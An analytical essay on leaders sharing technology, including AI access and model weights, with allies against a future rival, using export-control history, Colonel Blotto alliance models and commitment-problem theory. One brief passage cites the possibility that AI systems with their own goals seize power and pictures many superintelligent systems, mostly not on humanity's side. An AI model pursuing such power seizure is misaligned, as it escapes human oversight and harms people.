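# Sharing technology with allies to build a coalition against future threats

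## What the strategy is and what it must achieve

In the autumn of 1940, while German aircraft were attacking Britain nightly, the British sent scientists led by Sir Henry Tizard to the United States to disclose the cavity magnetron, a vacuum tube that made radar small enough to fit in an aircraft. They hoped American factories would produce it at scale, according to MIT News' *How the Tizard Mission paved the way for research at MIT*. The attack on Pearl Harbor was more than a year away, and Evanson notes in *The Tizard Mission* that it was still unclear whether the United States would join the war.

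The strategy is for a leader to share technology with a recipient in order to build a coalition against a future threat. The leader is the group, usually a state, that is ahead in the technology and decides whether to share it. The recipient is an ally or would-be ally. The future threat is a rival, present or expected, that the leader wants the coalition to resist. The leader makes a transfer whenever it gives the recipient goods, access, know-how or production capacity.

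The leader shares technology now in return for help later. If it equips a partner for a war that may come in ten years, it may wait ten years to find out whether the partner will help. Much of the strategy's difficulty comes from that delay.

### What the leader can hand over

| Transfer | Does the leader lose it by giving it? | Can the leader withdraw it? | How easily does it leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
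| Finished goods (tanks, chips) | Yes, unit by unit | Rarely, though it can stop spares and replacements | Recipients can resell or lose them; copying them takes skill |
| Access (use of a model or service the leader runs) | Only the capacity that serves the recipient | Yes, at once | Least, though thieves gain another way in |
| Know-how (how to design and make the thing) | No, but it is no longer the only one who knows | No | Rarely by accident; freely once the recipient chooses to teach it |
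| Production capacity (factories, machine tools) | Yes, the equipment and the money | In part, by cutting off parts and materials | Through the output and through the staff who learn to run it |

Goods and factories are rival resources, so a country that gives them away no longer has them. A chip in an ally's data centre, for example, is not training the leader's own models. Know-how is non-rival, so the leader keeps the knowledge it shares. Sharing it still changes the leader's position, because military advantage is relative. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing to build advanced AI, makes this point about AI in particular.

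Sharing know-how transfers more capability than selling equipment or products, according to the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976). A task force of industry executives and officials wrote it to advise the Pentagon on what to keep from Communist countries, and ranked exports by how much capability each one transfers. Design and manufacturing information combined with teaching ranked highest, because it quickly gives the receiver current practice and a base for further advances. Manufacturing equipment with only the information needed for one product ranked second, followed by products with detailed operating and maintenance instructions, whose embedded knowledge is usually dated by the time of sale. The task force thought that selling products alone did not usually transfer current technology at all.

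The task force thought that detailed know-how, which it called "hard earned and hard learned", was unlikely to pass to anyone inadvertently. But people can teach it, and a leader that has released it can neither take it back nor control it. The task force therefore worried about re-transfer, in which a friendly country passes the knowledge on. It did not trust signed promises about end use. It proposed that any member of CoCom, the Western allies' joint system of export control, that let a revolutionary technology through to a Communist country should get no more strategic know-how.

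Sharing production capacity also transfers know-how when the leader trains the workforce. For that reason, the task force put the "turnkey" factory, which the donor builds and hands over ready to run, at the most active end of its scale. A single machine can also matter a great deal if it is the one specialised item needed to complete a production line of otherwise ordinary equipment.

AI has made access a much more important option. A government that queries a model on the leader's servers never holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let it run the model itself. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider of cloud computing can grant, adjust or withdraw access as needed. Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the US government might offer other states, lists ways to control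 access short of cutting it off. The leader can offer a model that is one to three generations old or built for a narrow task, monitor use in real time, or slow the service down.

Downloadable model weights do not fit the table well. They are a finished product, but copying them costs almost nothing and the giver keeps the original. Once a recipient has the weights, the leader cannot shut them off. In terms of control, they are therefore like know-how, even if the recipient could not have trained the model.

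### How it differs from neighbouring policies

A leader can also keep the technology, sell it for profit, release it to everyone or share its benefits out of fairness. These policies overlap in practice and differ mainly in whom the leader excludes and what it wants in return.

A country that keeps the technology to itself gives up the coalition to preserve its lead. Few people argue for sharing with no one. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes two camps in the American debate over AI exports. The "control" camp thinks the risks of spreading the technology beyond a handful of close allies outweigh the benefits, and the "diffusion" camp thinks the opposite. Even the control camp leaves room for sharing with those close allies.

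A seller wants money and need not care what the customer does in a later war. Governments often want both the money and the alignment. The Export-Import Bank of the United States, which finances purchases of American goods abroad, authorised nearly $8 million for foreign purchases of US AI technology between January 2020 and September 2023, and Dennis and colleagues treat more such finance as a way to compete economically and counter Chinese influence at once. (The sum is tiny by the standards of the industry.)

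Open release gives the technology to the future threat along with everyone else, and the leader can ask for nothing in return. Sharing based on fairness would favor different recipients. Dennis and colleagues distinguish the geopolitical motive for sharing from two motives they call altruistic, supporting growth in poorer countries and helping those countries develop technology on their own terms. The countries with the strongest claim on fairness grounds may be of little use against the threat. Tech Policy Press' *The politics of AI benefit sharing* objects to strategic sharing for roughly this reason. It argues that such sharing may work in the near term but risks concentrating power further in the United States and China while most of the world gains little access or leverage.

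A leader sometimes shares technology with the rival it sees as a threat. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. This built no coalition, but *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites it as serving the leader's own interest, since an accident would have hurt both sides.

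Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which shifts it. He admits the line is fuzzy. A partner that is no stronger after the gift may be friendlier, but it is not much more use against the threat. A leader that wants real military help will therefore usually have to share some power, which is riskier than sharing only benefits.

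### What the leader hopes to gain, and what it risks

The hoped-for gains are of five sorts:

- Stronger partners. An ally with better defences carries more of the burden. Dennis and colleagues add that defensive cyber tools in other countries' hands can stop attacks before they spread across borders.
- Loyalty, whether from gratitude, shared interest or plain dependence on the leader's supplies.
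- Bases and supplies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which discusses whether an American AI project should include allies, argues that allies can share the cost and that several of them host the companies that make advanced chips.
- Common standards, so that equipment works together and members keep the same rules. Justen describes a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, "Chips for Peace", in which a coalition of states regulates AI at home and keeps dangerous capabilities from spreading, and shares benefits to make up for the burden.
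- Partners who do not buy from the rival. A recipient that takes technology from competing suppliers so as to depend on none is hedging, and a good enough offer from the leader may persuade it to stop.

The strategy also carries four risks. The first is a smaller lead. Sharing technology with an ally leaves the leader less far ahead of that ally, even when it puts the coalition further ahead of the threat, and sending scarce inputs such as chips abroad may slow the leader's own work.

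The second is defection, where the recipient leaves the leader's side or joins the threat. Even if recipients don't defect, the prospect of reward can distort their behaviour. Justen's example is a state that speeds up its own AI programme because it expects the United States to pay it to slow down.

Leakage, in which the technology reaches parties the leader did not choose, can happen even through a loyal ally if that ally's security is weak. In AI, each new holder of a valuable model gives spies another target.

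Finally, sharing the technology may provoke the threat that the coalition is meant to guard against. Justen notes that sharing better missile defences could upset long-standing deterrence, and that others may infer from the size of an offer how much the leader thinks the technology is worth. A rival that expects the coalition to be much stronger in five years has a reason to act before then.

Whether the trade pays depends on how likely the recipient is to stay loyal. Let *q* be that probability, *g* the strength a loyal recipient adds, *d* the damage a defector does with what it was given, and *l* the expected cost of leakage, provocation and the smaller lead. Sharing beats keeping when

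*qg* > (1 − *q*)*d* + *l*.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if sharing know-how gives *g* = 10, *d* = 30 and *l* = 1, the leader needs *q* above about 0.78. If the leader instead shares access to the same technology and can cut it off, *g* falls to 6, but *d* falls to 2 and *l* to 0.5, so a *q* of about 0.32 is enough. Sharing access therefore requires much less trust but builds a weaker partner. This calculation leaves out a good deal, most importantly that sharing the technology may itself change *q*.

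### Why promises may not hold

The bargain depends on two promises that no court enforces. The recipient promises to stand by the leader after growing stronger, and the leader promises to keep supplying and protecting the recipient after getting what it wanted. A commitment problem exists when one side cannot bind itself to keep a deal once power has shifted. The other side can foresee this, so the deal may fail even though both sides would gain from it and are sincere when they agree to it.

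Forethought, a research organisation, gives the example of a deal in which middle powers supply the United States with advanced chips in exchange for access to its best AI systems. Once the United States has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, it may be strong enough to do without its suppliers and could then cut them off. Forethought tentatively suggests kill switches that would let the allies destroy American data centres if access stopped, a drastic remedy meant for a late stage when the stakes are plain to everyone.

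Justen's remedies are more conventional. They include a record of kept promises, outside inspection, treaties, and deals made in small, reversible steps. Parties might also place valuable assets with a neutral body and forfeit them if they cheat.

It is hard to see how any transfer could fully reassure both the leader and the recipient, because its form determines which of them bears the risk. Revocable access protects the leader against a disloyal recipient but exposes the recipient to blackmail. Dennis and colleagues describe how a country might come to run its economy and public services on foreign AI and then face a threat to switch it off. Know-how cannot be taken back, so sharing it frees the recipient from that threat but leaves the leader with nothing to withhold.

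### Why advanced AI raises the question

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all others. One route to it, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), is a cyberattack that completely disables a rival's means of retaliation. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes two people who expect AI to give a similar advantage, though it argues against their conclusion that this justifies a race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks superintelligence will give a military advantage comparable perhaps only with nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called for a coalition of democracies to seek "robust military superiority" through AI.

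A leader with a lead of that size could choose whom to equip and on what terms, and could break almost any promise with few consequences. With a smaller lead, it needs its allies and so has a reason to keep its promises to them. Justen thinks the ordinary remedies may stop working as the lead approaches that size. The belief that the leader is close, even if mistaken, is enough to make other states refuse deals they would otherwise want. If he is right, a leader that wants a coalition has to build it early.

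A lead in AI may never let one party dominate all its rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give dominance over rivals with today's systems but not over rivals only slightly behind. Slow progress in robotics may limit how fast anyone can turn designs into weapons. Competitors may steal the models, and states that fear subjection may resort to sabotage or even missile strikes. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that if AI spreads gradually through economies, as industrial technology did, the first developer need not end up dominant. In these cases, the leader would be one strong party among several, and alliances would matter as they have in the past.

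The leader might not be a state, or even human. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes how senior officials in a government or an AI project could gain exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy and persuasion. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says the pursuit of decisive advantage may be "fundamentally flawed" because the AI systems may have their own goals and seize power for themselves. *The polarity problem* considers a world with many superintelligent systems, a minority of them on humanity's side, and suggests that people might keep some influence as junior members of a coalition, much as small states do. In that world, humanity would either receive shared technology or be left out.

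### What each kind of evidence could settle

Formal models can show under which assumptions sharing technology benefits the giver, and whether that result depends on loyalty, leakage or how fast power shifts. They cannot establish how often those assumptions hold. Experiments test whether people, and more recently AI agents, behave as the models assume, but the experimenter sets the rules and the stakes are far below national survival.

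Statistics on states cover decisions with stakes closer to the real ones. Records of nuclear assistance and arms supplies can show whether recipients on average became stronger or more compliant, but leaders choose whom to supply, so a loyal recipient may have been loyal before the first shipment. Historical cases can show the order of events and what each side expected at the time, but there are few of them, and the famous ones are famous partly because of how they ended.

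The AI-sharing programmes of 2025 and 2026 show what leaders now offer and what they hold back, but they are too recent to show whether a recipient stays loyal when loyalty goes against its interests. There is no record of sharing by a leader near decisive advantage, so the case for or against it has to rest on argument. That argument can be no more reliable than the guesses behind it about how large the lead will be and how long it will last.

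## Models of a gift to an ally who faces the same enemy

A leader would not need its ally's promise if the gift itself left the leader better off. Game theorists have found conditions under which it does. In their models, two players fight a common enemy on separate fronts, and one gives the other part of its forces before the fighting starts. The recipient gives nothing back and fights only for itself. The giver can still benefit, because the enemy responds by moving forces towards the recipient.

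### Colonel Blotto and General Lotto

These models build on the Colonel Blotto game, in which two players with limited budgets divide them among several simultaneous contests. Neither sees the other's division beforehand, and whoever commits more to a contest takes its whole value. A player whose division is predictable can be beaten. For example, if one side spreads 99 soldiers evenly over three fields, an opponent with 99 can send 0, 49 and 50 and win two of them. A good player therefore picks the division at random, with carefully chosen odds.

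The mathematician Émile Borel posed the game in 1921 and solved it for equal budgets and three equally valuable fields. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) recounts the slow progress that followed. Gross and Wagner solved the case of unequal budgets on two fields in a 1950 memorandum to the US Air Force, which also gave the game its name. Their solution remained the state of the art until 2006, when the economist Brian Roberson solved the case of unequal budgets on three or more equally valuable fields.

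The General Lotto game relaxes one rule. A player's budget has to hold only on average over its random choices, so on any one draw it may spend more than it has. No real army can do that, but the change yields simple formulas for any budgets and values, and with very many contests the payoffs match those of Colonel Blotto. Let *V* be the total value of the contests on a front, *X* the player's budget and *XA* the budget that the adversary, A, sends there. The player then expects to win

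- *V* · *X* / (2 · *XA*) if *X* is at most *XA*, and
- *V* · (1 − *XA* / (2 · *X*)) if *X* is larger.

A player competing against A expects to win half the value if their budgets are equal, three quarters if its budget is twice A's, and a quarter if its budget is half A's.

A expects to win whatever value the player does not win. Against a player with budget *X*, A gains *V* / (2 · *X*) for each unit it commits until it has matched *X*. After that, each further unit gains less, with a marginal return of *V* · *X* / (2 · *XA*²). A compares only these returns when it divides its forces between two opponents.

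### A gift worked through

Kovenock and Roberson (2008), in *Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with application to the economics of alliances*, put two such games side by side. Play runs in three stages:

1. Players 1 and 2 may move part of one player's budget to the other.
2. A sees the new budgets and divides its own budget between the two fronts.
3. Each player fights A on its own front and keeps only what it wins there.

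Shah and Marden (2026) illustrate the effect with an example in *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games*. Player 1 has a budget of 0.4 and fights for contests worth 12. Player 2, the possible giver, has a budget of 1.6 and fights for contests worth 10. Their shared enemy, A, has a budget of 1. We calculated the payoffs below from the paper's formulas.

With no gift, A's first forces return 12 / (2 · 0.4) = 15 per unit against player 1 but only 10 / (2 · 1.6) = 3.125 per unit against player 2. A therefore sends forces against player 1 until the return there falls to 3.125, which happens when 12 · 0.4 / (2 · *XA*²) = 3.125, or *XA* = 0.876. A sends the remaining 0.124 against player 2. Player 1 expects 12 · 0.4 / (2 · 0.876), about 2.74, and player 2 expects 10 · (1 − 0.124 / 3.2), about 9.61.

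Suppose player 2 now gives 0.2 to player 1, so that player 1 has 0.6 and player 2 has 1.4. This weakens player 2, so A's return against it rises from 3.125 to 3.57. But A's return against player 1 rises more, from 2.4 to 12 · 0.6 / 2 = 3.6 on the last unit of A's budget. A had outmatched player 1 so heavily that extra forces added little, and they add more now that player 1 is stronger. Because 3.6 exceeds 3.57, A sends everything against player 1. Both players gain from the gift, since player 1's expected payoff rises to 3.6 and player 2 wins all 10 unopposed.

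A gift of 0.8 is too large. It leaves player 1 with a budget of 1.2 and player 2 with 0.8, and A's first units bring 5 against player 1 and 6.25 against player 2. A now uses 0.894 of its budget against player 1, the giver. Player 1 expects about 11.47 and player 2 about 4.47.

| Gift from player 2 | Budgets of players 1 and 2 | A's forces against 1 and 2 | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects | Together |
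|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 and 1.6 | 0.876 and 0.124 | 2.74 | 9.61 | 12.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.949 and 0.051 | 3.16 | 9.83 | 12.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 and 1.4 | 1 and 0 | 3.60 | 10 | 13.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 1 and 0 | 5.40 | 10 | 15.40 |
| Just under 0.69 | 1.09 and 0.91 | 1 and 0 | 6.50 | 10 | 16.50 |
| Just over 0.69 | 1.09 and 0.91 | 0.091 and 0.909 | 11.50 | 5 | 16.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 and 0.8 | 0.106 and 0.894 | 11.47 | 4.47 | 15.94 |

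A gift of about 0.19 is enough to clear the giver's front. Between there and 0.69, a larger gift helps the recipient without reducing the giver's payoff. At 0.69 the two budgets are proportional to the values of the fronts, and A is indifferent about which player it attacks. If the gift is slightly larger than that, the giver's payoff halves and the recipient's jumps from 6.5 to 11.5, so the recipient would like the giver to go slightly past 0.69. A giver that cares only about its own front has no reason to give more than about 0.19, apart from a margin for error.

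### Who gives to whom, and why the enemy must see it

Kovenock and Roberson worked out, for any budgets and values, when such a gift exists. They call the arrangement a self-enforcing alliance without commitment, because neither side has to promise anything about what happens after the transfer. The giver always has more resources than the recipient, both in absolute terms and relative to the value of their fronts.

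The richer player must also be rich enough. Call the fronts' values *V1* and *V2*, the budgets *X1* and *X2*, and set A's budget to 1. If A outspends player 1 on its front but not player 2, as in the worked game, both can gain exactly when

*X1* + *X2* > 2 · √(*V2* · *X1* / (*V1* · *X2*)).

In the worked game the left side is 2 and the right side about 0.91, so the condition holds with plenty to spare. If A is strong enough to outspend both players on their own fronts, the condition becomes

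1 − *X1* / *X2* > 2 · √(*V2* · *X1* / (*V1* · *X2*)).

This condition is much harder to meet. With two fronts of equal value, the giver needs about 5.8 times the recipient's budget. If A is already sending everything against player 1, player 2 wins all its contests without giving and has nothing to gain from a gift.

In all these cases, the giver's willingness limits the gift, because the recipient never turns down a gift that the giver would gain from making. If the two could commit to dividing their winnings after the fighting, they would transfer resources in almost every game until budgets matched the values of the fronts, and the recipient would compensate the giver where necessary. In the worked game, the giver can reach the edge of that joint optimum without compensation, but Kovenock and Roberson show that this is true only for some starting budgets. For others, allies who cannot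 make such a commitment miss part of the joint gain.

The giver can gain only if A observes the gift and reacts to it, because a smaller budget never raises a player's payoff when A's forces stay put. Suppose player 2 gives away 0.2 while A keeps its original division of 0.876 and 0.124. The giver's payoff falls from 9.61 to 9.56. The recipient gets 4.11, compared with 3.6 from an open gift, because A sends no extra forces against it. The giver therefore wants A to know about the gift, while the recipient would rather keep it secret.

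Kovenock and Roberson give several reasons to think A can react to the gift. Transfers between allies take time to negotiate and may be announced publicly, while A can shift forces inside territory it controls. The gift is also a more credible commitment than one player's redeployment of its own troops, because both allies would have to agree to undo it. Kovenock and Roberson think the model may help explain American Lend-Lease aid to the Soviet Union. Their reasons fit shipments of tanks better than secret designs, which the enemy cannot respond to until the finished weapon appears.

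The result also departs from the older economics of alliances. Since Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser's work in the 1960s, economists had mostly treated defence as something like a public good, where one ally's spending directly protects the others. Kovenock and Roberson deliberately removed that protection by making the resource in their model rival and having neither player care how the other's front turns out. They still reach a version of Olson's "exploitation hypothesis", which holds that the larger members of an alliance carry a disproportionate share of its cost, but in their model the larger member does so because it benefits from doing so.

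### Giving up contests instead of forces

Allies can also divide the work through what Shah and Marden call a contest transfer, in which one player withdraws from some contests and leaves them to the other. A political party does this when it stands aside in certain districts, as does a firm when it agrees to stay out of a market.

If the weak player 1 in the worked game hands over contests worth 1, both fronts are worth 11, and A sends 0.8 against player 1 instead of 0.876. Player 1 then expects 2.75, slightly more than its original 2.74, and player 2 expects 10.31. Player 1 gives away a twelfth of what it was fighting for without lowering its expected payoff, because it can defend the rest a little better.

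Shah and Marden prove two theorems that compare transfers of budget, transfers of contests and joint transfers of both. One theorem covers when a transfer can make each player better off. Budget transfers and contest transfers can each do this only in a limited set of games, and the two sets only partly overlap. Joint transfers can do it in almost all games. Exceptions exist, but the probability of getting one would be zero if budgets and values were drawn at random.

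*Battlefield Transfers in Coalitional Blotto Games* (Shah and Marden, 2024) had already proved the result on joint transfers, and two of its examples show what such transfers add. In both, player 1 has a budget of 0.6, player 2 has 1, and their opponent A has 1. When player 1's front is worth 1.2 and player 2's is worth 1, a gift from player 2 can help both. When the two values are swapped, neither a gift nor a contest transfer alone can help both, but the players can still gain by trading. If player 1 gives up contests worth 0.1 and receives 0.05 of player 2's budget, player 1's payoff rises from 0.424 to 0.447 and player 2's from 1.024 to 1.063 by the paper's formulas. In effect, the weaker ally receives equipment in exchange for letting the stronger one take over part of its front.

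The other theorem shows that all three methods can reach the same maximum sum of the two payoffs. In the worked game that maximum is 16.5, and the players can reach it with either a budget gift of 0.69 or a contest transfer of 7.6. Shah and Marden correctly conclude that allies who care only about their joint result can pick whichever method is convenient, but few allies are like that. A contest transfer just short of 7.6 leaves player 1 with about 2.2, less than it had before the alliance. Player 1 would agree only if it could trust player 2 to share the proceeds, which brings back the commitment problem that self-enforcing gifts avoid.

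### Waste, mistakes and luck

The basic model assumes that the whole gift arrives, that everyone knows everyone's budget, and that the larger force always wins. Later papers relax these assumptions one at a time, and the basic result still holds, but in a weaker form.

*Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games* (Shah, Paarporn and Marden, 2024) assumes that part of the gift is lost in transfer. However small the fraction that arrives, both players gain in some games, but any particular game has a minimum fraction that must arrive for both to gain. In the paper's example, with fronts worth 1 and 1.2 and budgets of 0.5 and 1.5, at least 51% of the gift has to arrive for both to gain, while about 9% is enough to raise their joint payoff. For Shah and Marden's game of 0.4 and 1.6, the same formula gives a lower minimum for both to gain, about 32%.

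The lost fraction can be read as transport, retraining or equipment that does not work with the recipient's own. It does not cover leakage, because whatever is lost in this model helps nobody, while leaked technology may strengthen A.

Uncertainty about budgets can be more damaging. In *Forming Alliances in the Fog of War*, Hakobyan, Shah and Marden (2026) ask when a single gift benefits both allies across the whole range of budgets they think possible. In their model, A knows every budget, but the two allies are uncertain about either A's budget or each other's. For any level of uncertainty below 100%, they find a range of games in which such a gift exists. In Shah and Marden's game, however, the theorem allows an error of only about 12% in the estimate of A's budget. If A has less than 0.876 instead of 1, it would use its whole budget against player 1 even without the gift, so the giver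 gains nothing. The games that tolerate the largest errors have an A far stronger than both allies together and a giver far richer than the recipient.

A giver can also be harmed by misjudging how much its ally has. A giver that hands over 0.2 is safe unless the recipient secretly has more than 1.48. But if it hands over 0.6 and the recipient has just over 0.6 rather than the 0.4 it admits to, A will turn on the giver. The recipient also learns about the giver from the offer. Hakobyan and colleagues point out that a sensible giver makes an offer only if it will still be the relatively stronger player afterwards, so the recipient can rule out a giver too weak to meet that condition.

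The rule for winning a contest makes a bigger difference. In Blotto and Lotto games, the larger force always wins, as the highest bid does in an auction. *The robustness of 'enemy-of-my-enemy-is-my-friend' alliances* (Rietzke and Roberson, 2013) compares this with a lottery rule, under which a larger force only improves a player's odds. The two rules lead to identical transfers for all budgets and values if allies can bind themselves to share their winnings, but only in some games if they can't.

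In the worked game, the gift hurts the giver if a player's chance of winning each contest equals its share of the forces there, so that its expected payoff from a front is *V* · *X* / (*X* + *XA*). Without a gift, A sends about 0.66 against player 1, and players 1 and 2 expect 4.52 and 8.25. After player 2 gives 0.2, A sends almost the same amount, 0.65, and the players expect 5.75 and 8.01. With these fronts, player 2 would need to start with about 5.1 times player 1's budget to gain from giving, but it has only four times. The gift works so well in the original game partly because small differences in strength there can redirect A's whole army. Where luck plays a large part in battle, a leader should expect less from this mechanism.

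### How far the models apply to sharing technology

The budget in these models is a rival resource, meaning the giver loses whatever it gives away, so the models fit tanks or chips better than know-how. In this respect at least, they understate the case for sharing know-how. If player 2 could raise player 1 from 0.4 to 0.6 without losing anything, A would again send everything against player 1, and the payoffs would again be 3.6 and 10. If the giver kept its full 1.6, the recipient could also grow to 1.92 before A turned on the giver, compared with 1.09 when the resource is rival.

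In the worked game, the giver (player 2) gains only because A stops attacking it and attacks the recipient (player 1) instead. The recipient is still better off, but it faces more enemy forces after the gift. An ally that understands this may ask for more, or may refuse equipment that makes it the next target. The leader may not want the shift either. In the models, the leader has no stake in the ally's front, but leaders often build coalitions for the sake of an ally's bases or factories. If the advanced chips come from the ally's territory, a gift that draws the enemy there could leave the leader worse off even though its own front is no longer under attack.

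The models also limit what A can do. Its budget is fixed, and it moves only after the transfer is complete. Because A cannot build up its forces in response or strike before the gift arrives, the models cannot be used to study whether a gift would provoke it. They also have only one round. A leader that arms a partner against a threat ten years away has to guess A's future budget, and 12% is a small margin for error over that period.

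The most important restriction is that the recipient can use what it receives only against A. It cannot sell the equipment, sit out the war or make peace, and it cannot turn on the giver, because the two never meet in any contest. In the earlier inequality, this means the probability of loyalty *q* equals 1 and a defector's damage *d* never arises. Even with an ally this reliable, in many games no gift leaves the giver better off.

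## Models in which the recipient may become a rival

In coalitional Blotto games, the recipient can never fight the giver. In models where it can, the giver has to weigh what the recipient would add as a loyal ally against what it would take away as a defector. Sharing know-how can then leave the giver worse off, even if the transfer uses none of the giver's resources.

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. The leader has a strength of 10, the ally 2 and the threat 12, and a side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the total strength. In the first period, the leader decides whether to share know-how, which would raise the ally's strength to 6 and leave the leader's at 10. War comes in the second period, and the ally either fights beside the leader or joins the threat. The last column of the table covers sharing access instead of know-how. Access raises the ally's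 strength to 5, but it falls back to 2 if the leader withdraws access.

| Leader's chance of winning | No transfer | Know-how | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally stays loyal | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Ally joins the threat | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

If sharing know-how doesn't change the risk that an ally defects, sharing benefits the leader as long as that risk is below about 55%. The break-even risk is the threat's strength divided by the combined strength of the threat and the leader, here 12/(12 + 10), regardless of how much the leader shares. A leader with a strength of 36 would need the risk to be below 25%. A leader that is far ahead should therefore be choosier about its allies than one that is behind, because it has more to lose if an ally defects.

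Sharing know-how may also change the risk that the ally defects. If it cuts that risk from 50% to 20%, the leader's chance of winning rises from 0.46 to 0.53. The know-how alone would have added less than 0.01 and the lower risk alone about 0.025, so most of the gain comes from combining the two. But sharing could instead raise the risk, because an ally that can defend itself may need the leader less. If the risk starts at 20% and sharing pushes it above about 41%, the leader would do better to keep the know-how.

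### Why a promise does not remove the risk

The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a commitment problem can prevent states from reaching a bargain even when they understand each other perfectly. Because war is destructive, there is always some peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. But a side that is about to grow stronger will be able to demand better terms later, and it cannot commit itself not to demand them. The declining side may then attack first, even if it does not expect to be attacked, because the peace terms it would later have to accept may be bad enough to make war preferable.

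Fearon illustrates this with 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a more aggressive Russian policy there. Fearon thinks such a deal was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He doubts, however, that German fear of Russia's growth produced the war by itself.

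*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) works out how large a shift in power has to be to cause war. Let *p* be the rising side's chance of winning a war today, Δ how much that chance is about to grow, and *c* the fraction of the disputed value that a war would destroy.

- If the declining side fights now, it expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*).
- If it waits, it will have to offer the rising side what that side could then get by fighting, (*p* + Δ)(1 − *c*), and can keep only 1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *c*).

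When both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining side prefers to fight if

Δ(1 − *c*) > *c*.

Powell shows that the same mechanism explains wars over first-strike advantages and over territory that is a source of power. In each case, fighting breaks out when the shift in power from one round of bargaining to the next is larger than what the two sides would gain by keeping the peace.

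In the illustration, the threat is the declining side. Sharing know-how raises a loyal coalition's chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.57, so by Powell's condition the threat would attack before delivery only if war destroyed less than about 7% of what was at stake. A gift that brought the ally to 20 would raise that limit to about 18%, so larger gifts are more provocative.

The condition also applies between the leader and its ally. If they later quarrel with no one else involved, the ally's chance of prevailing is 2/12 (0.17) without the know-how and 6/16 (0.38) with it. With better odds, the ally can demand more whenever the two divide something, such as trade or the command of joint forces, even if it never fights or changes sides. A leader that expects this may hold back the know-how even from an ally whose intentions it trusts.

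Fearon describes a similar difficulty with strategic territory, where a concession improves the other side's bargaining position later. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for defending Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more. The Winter War followed, although both sides clearly wanted to avoid it. Transferring technology is more like ceding the islands than like Russia's growth before 1914, because the leader itself decides whether power will shift.

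Both models treat a state as a single actor whose aims never change, so they leave out an obvious cause of defection, a change in the ally's government. Powell relaxes this assumption in one variant, where a ruling faction chooses between war and a settlement while a rival faction waits to replace it. The rulers may choose a war that is bad for the country if winning it makes them more likely to stay in power. An ally's rulers could likewise judge an alliance by whether it keeps them in office.

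### What can replace a promise

The leader can ensure that an ally loses capability if it defects. In the illustration, an ally with access brings only 2 to the threat's side when it defects, because the leader switches the access off. Sharing access is therefore better than sharing nothing unless the ally is certain to defect, provided that the shutdown works in time and serving the ally doesn't reduce the leader's own capacity. Dependence on spare parts or fuel has a similar but slower effect, since the ally can fight on until its stocks run out. However, an ally that fears blackmail may respond by hedging.

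Another substitute is to deliver the technology in stages. Powell describes a model from Fearon's later work in which two states bargain over territory that affects the odds in a war, so each concession strengthens the state that receives it. The states never fight as long as small concessions shift the odds only slightly. Powell then adds a mountain pass or river that changes the odds abruptly, and war becomes possible. In a version of the model where war destroys a fixed fraction *c* of the value, the jump has to be at least *c*/(1 − *c*) to guarantee a war.

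Neither author writes about technology transfer, but their reasoning applies to it. If the leader raises the ally's strength from 2 to 4 and then from 4 to 6, the coalition's chance of winning rises by about 0.04 and then 0.03, instead of 0.07 at once. By Powell's condition, the threat would then attack only if war destroyed less than about 4% of the value. The leader can also stop after the first stage. If the ally defects at that point, the leader's chance of winning is 0.38, instead of 0.36 after the full transfer.

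Staging has two weaknesses. First, some technology, such as the specialised machine that completes an otherwise ordinary production line, is like Powell's mountain pass and cannot be handed over in stages. Second, a schedule with a known last delivery gives the ally no reason to stay loyal afterwards. The arrangement is more stable when the leader keeps improving the technology and the ally keeps wanting the next version.

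### Partners who could expel each other

Allies also have reason to fear the leader. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models a group whose members cannot make binding promises. Members who together hold more than half of the group's strength can expel the rest, but before joining an expulsion, each considers whether it would be expelled next. A coalition is stable only if it contains no smaller group that could expel the rest and would itself be stable.

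A coalition of two unequal members is never stable under this rule, since the stronger has more than half of the total strength. Three members can be stable if none of them has more than half, because if two expelled the third, the stronger of the pair could then expel the weaker. Strength can even be a disadvantage. Members with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 will expel a fourth with a strength of 10, because together they are stronger than it and none of them is stronger than the other two combined.

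The rule gives the leader a reason to share. After the gift, the leader has 10, the ally 6 and the threat 12. The leader and the ally could eliminate the threat together, but the leader would then have 10 of the remaining 16 and could expel the ally. The ally is therefore better off if the threat survives. It may still help defend the leader, but not help eliminate the threat.

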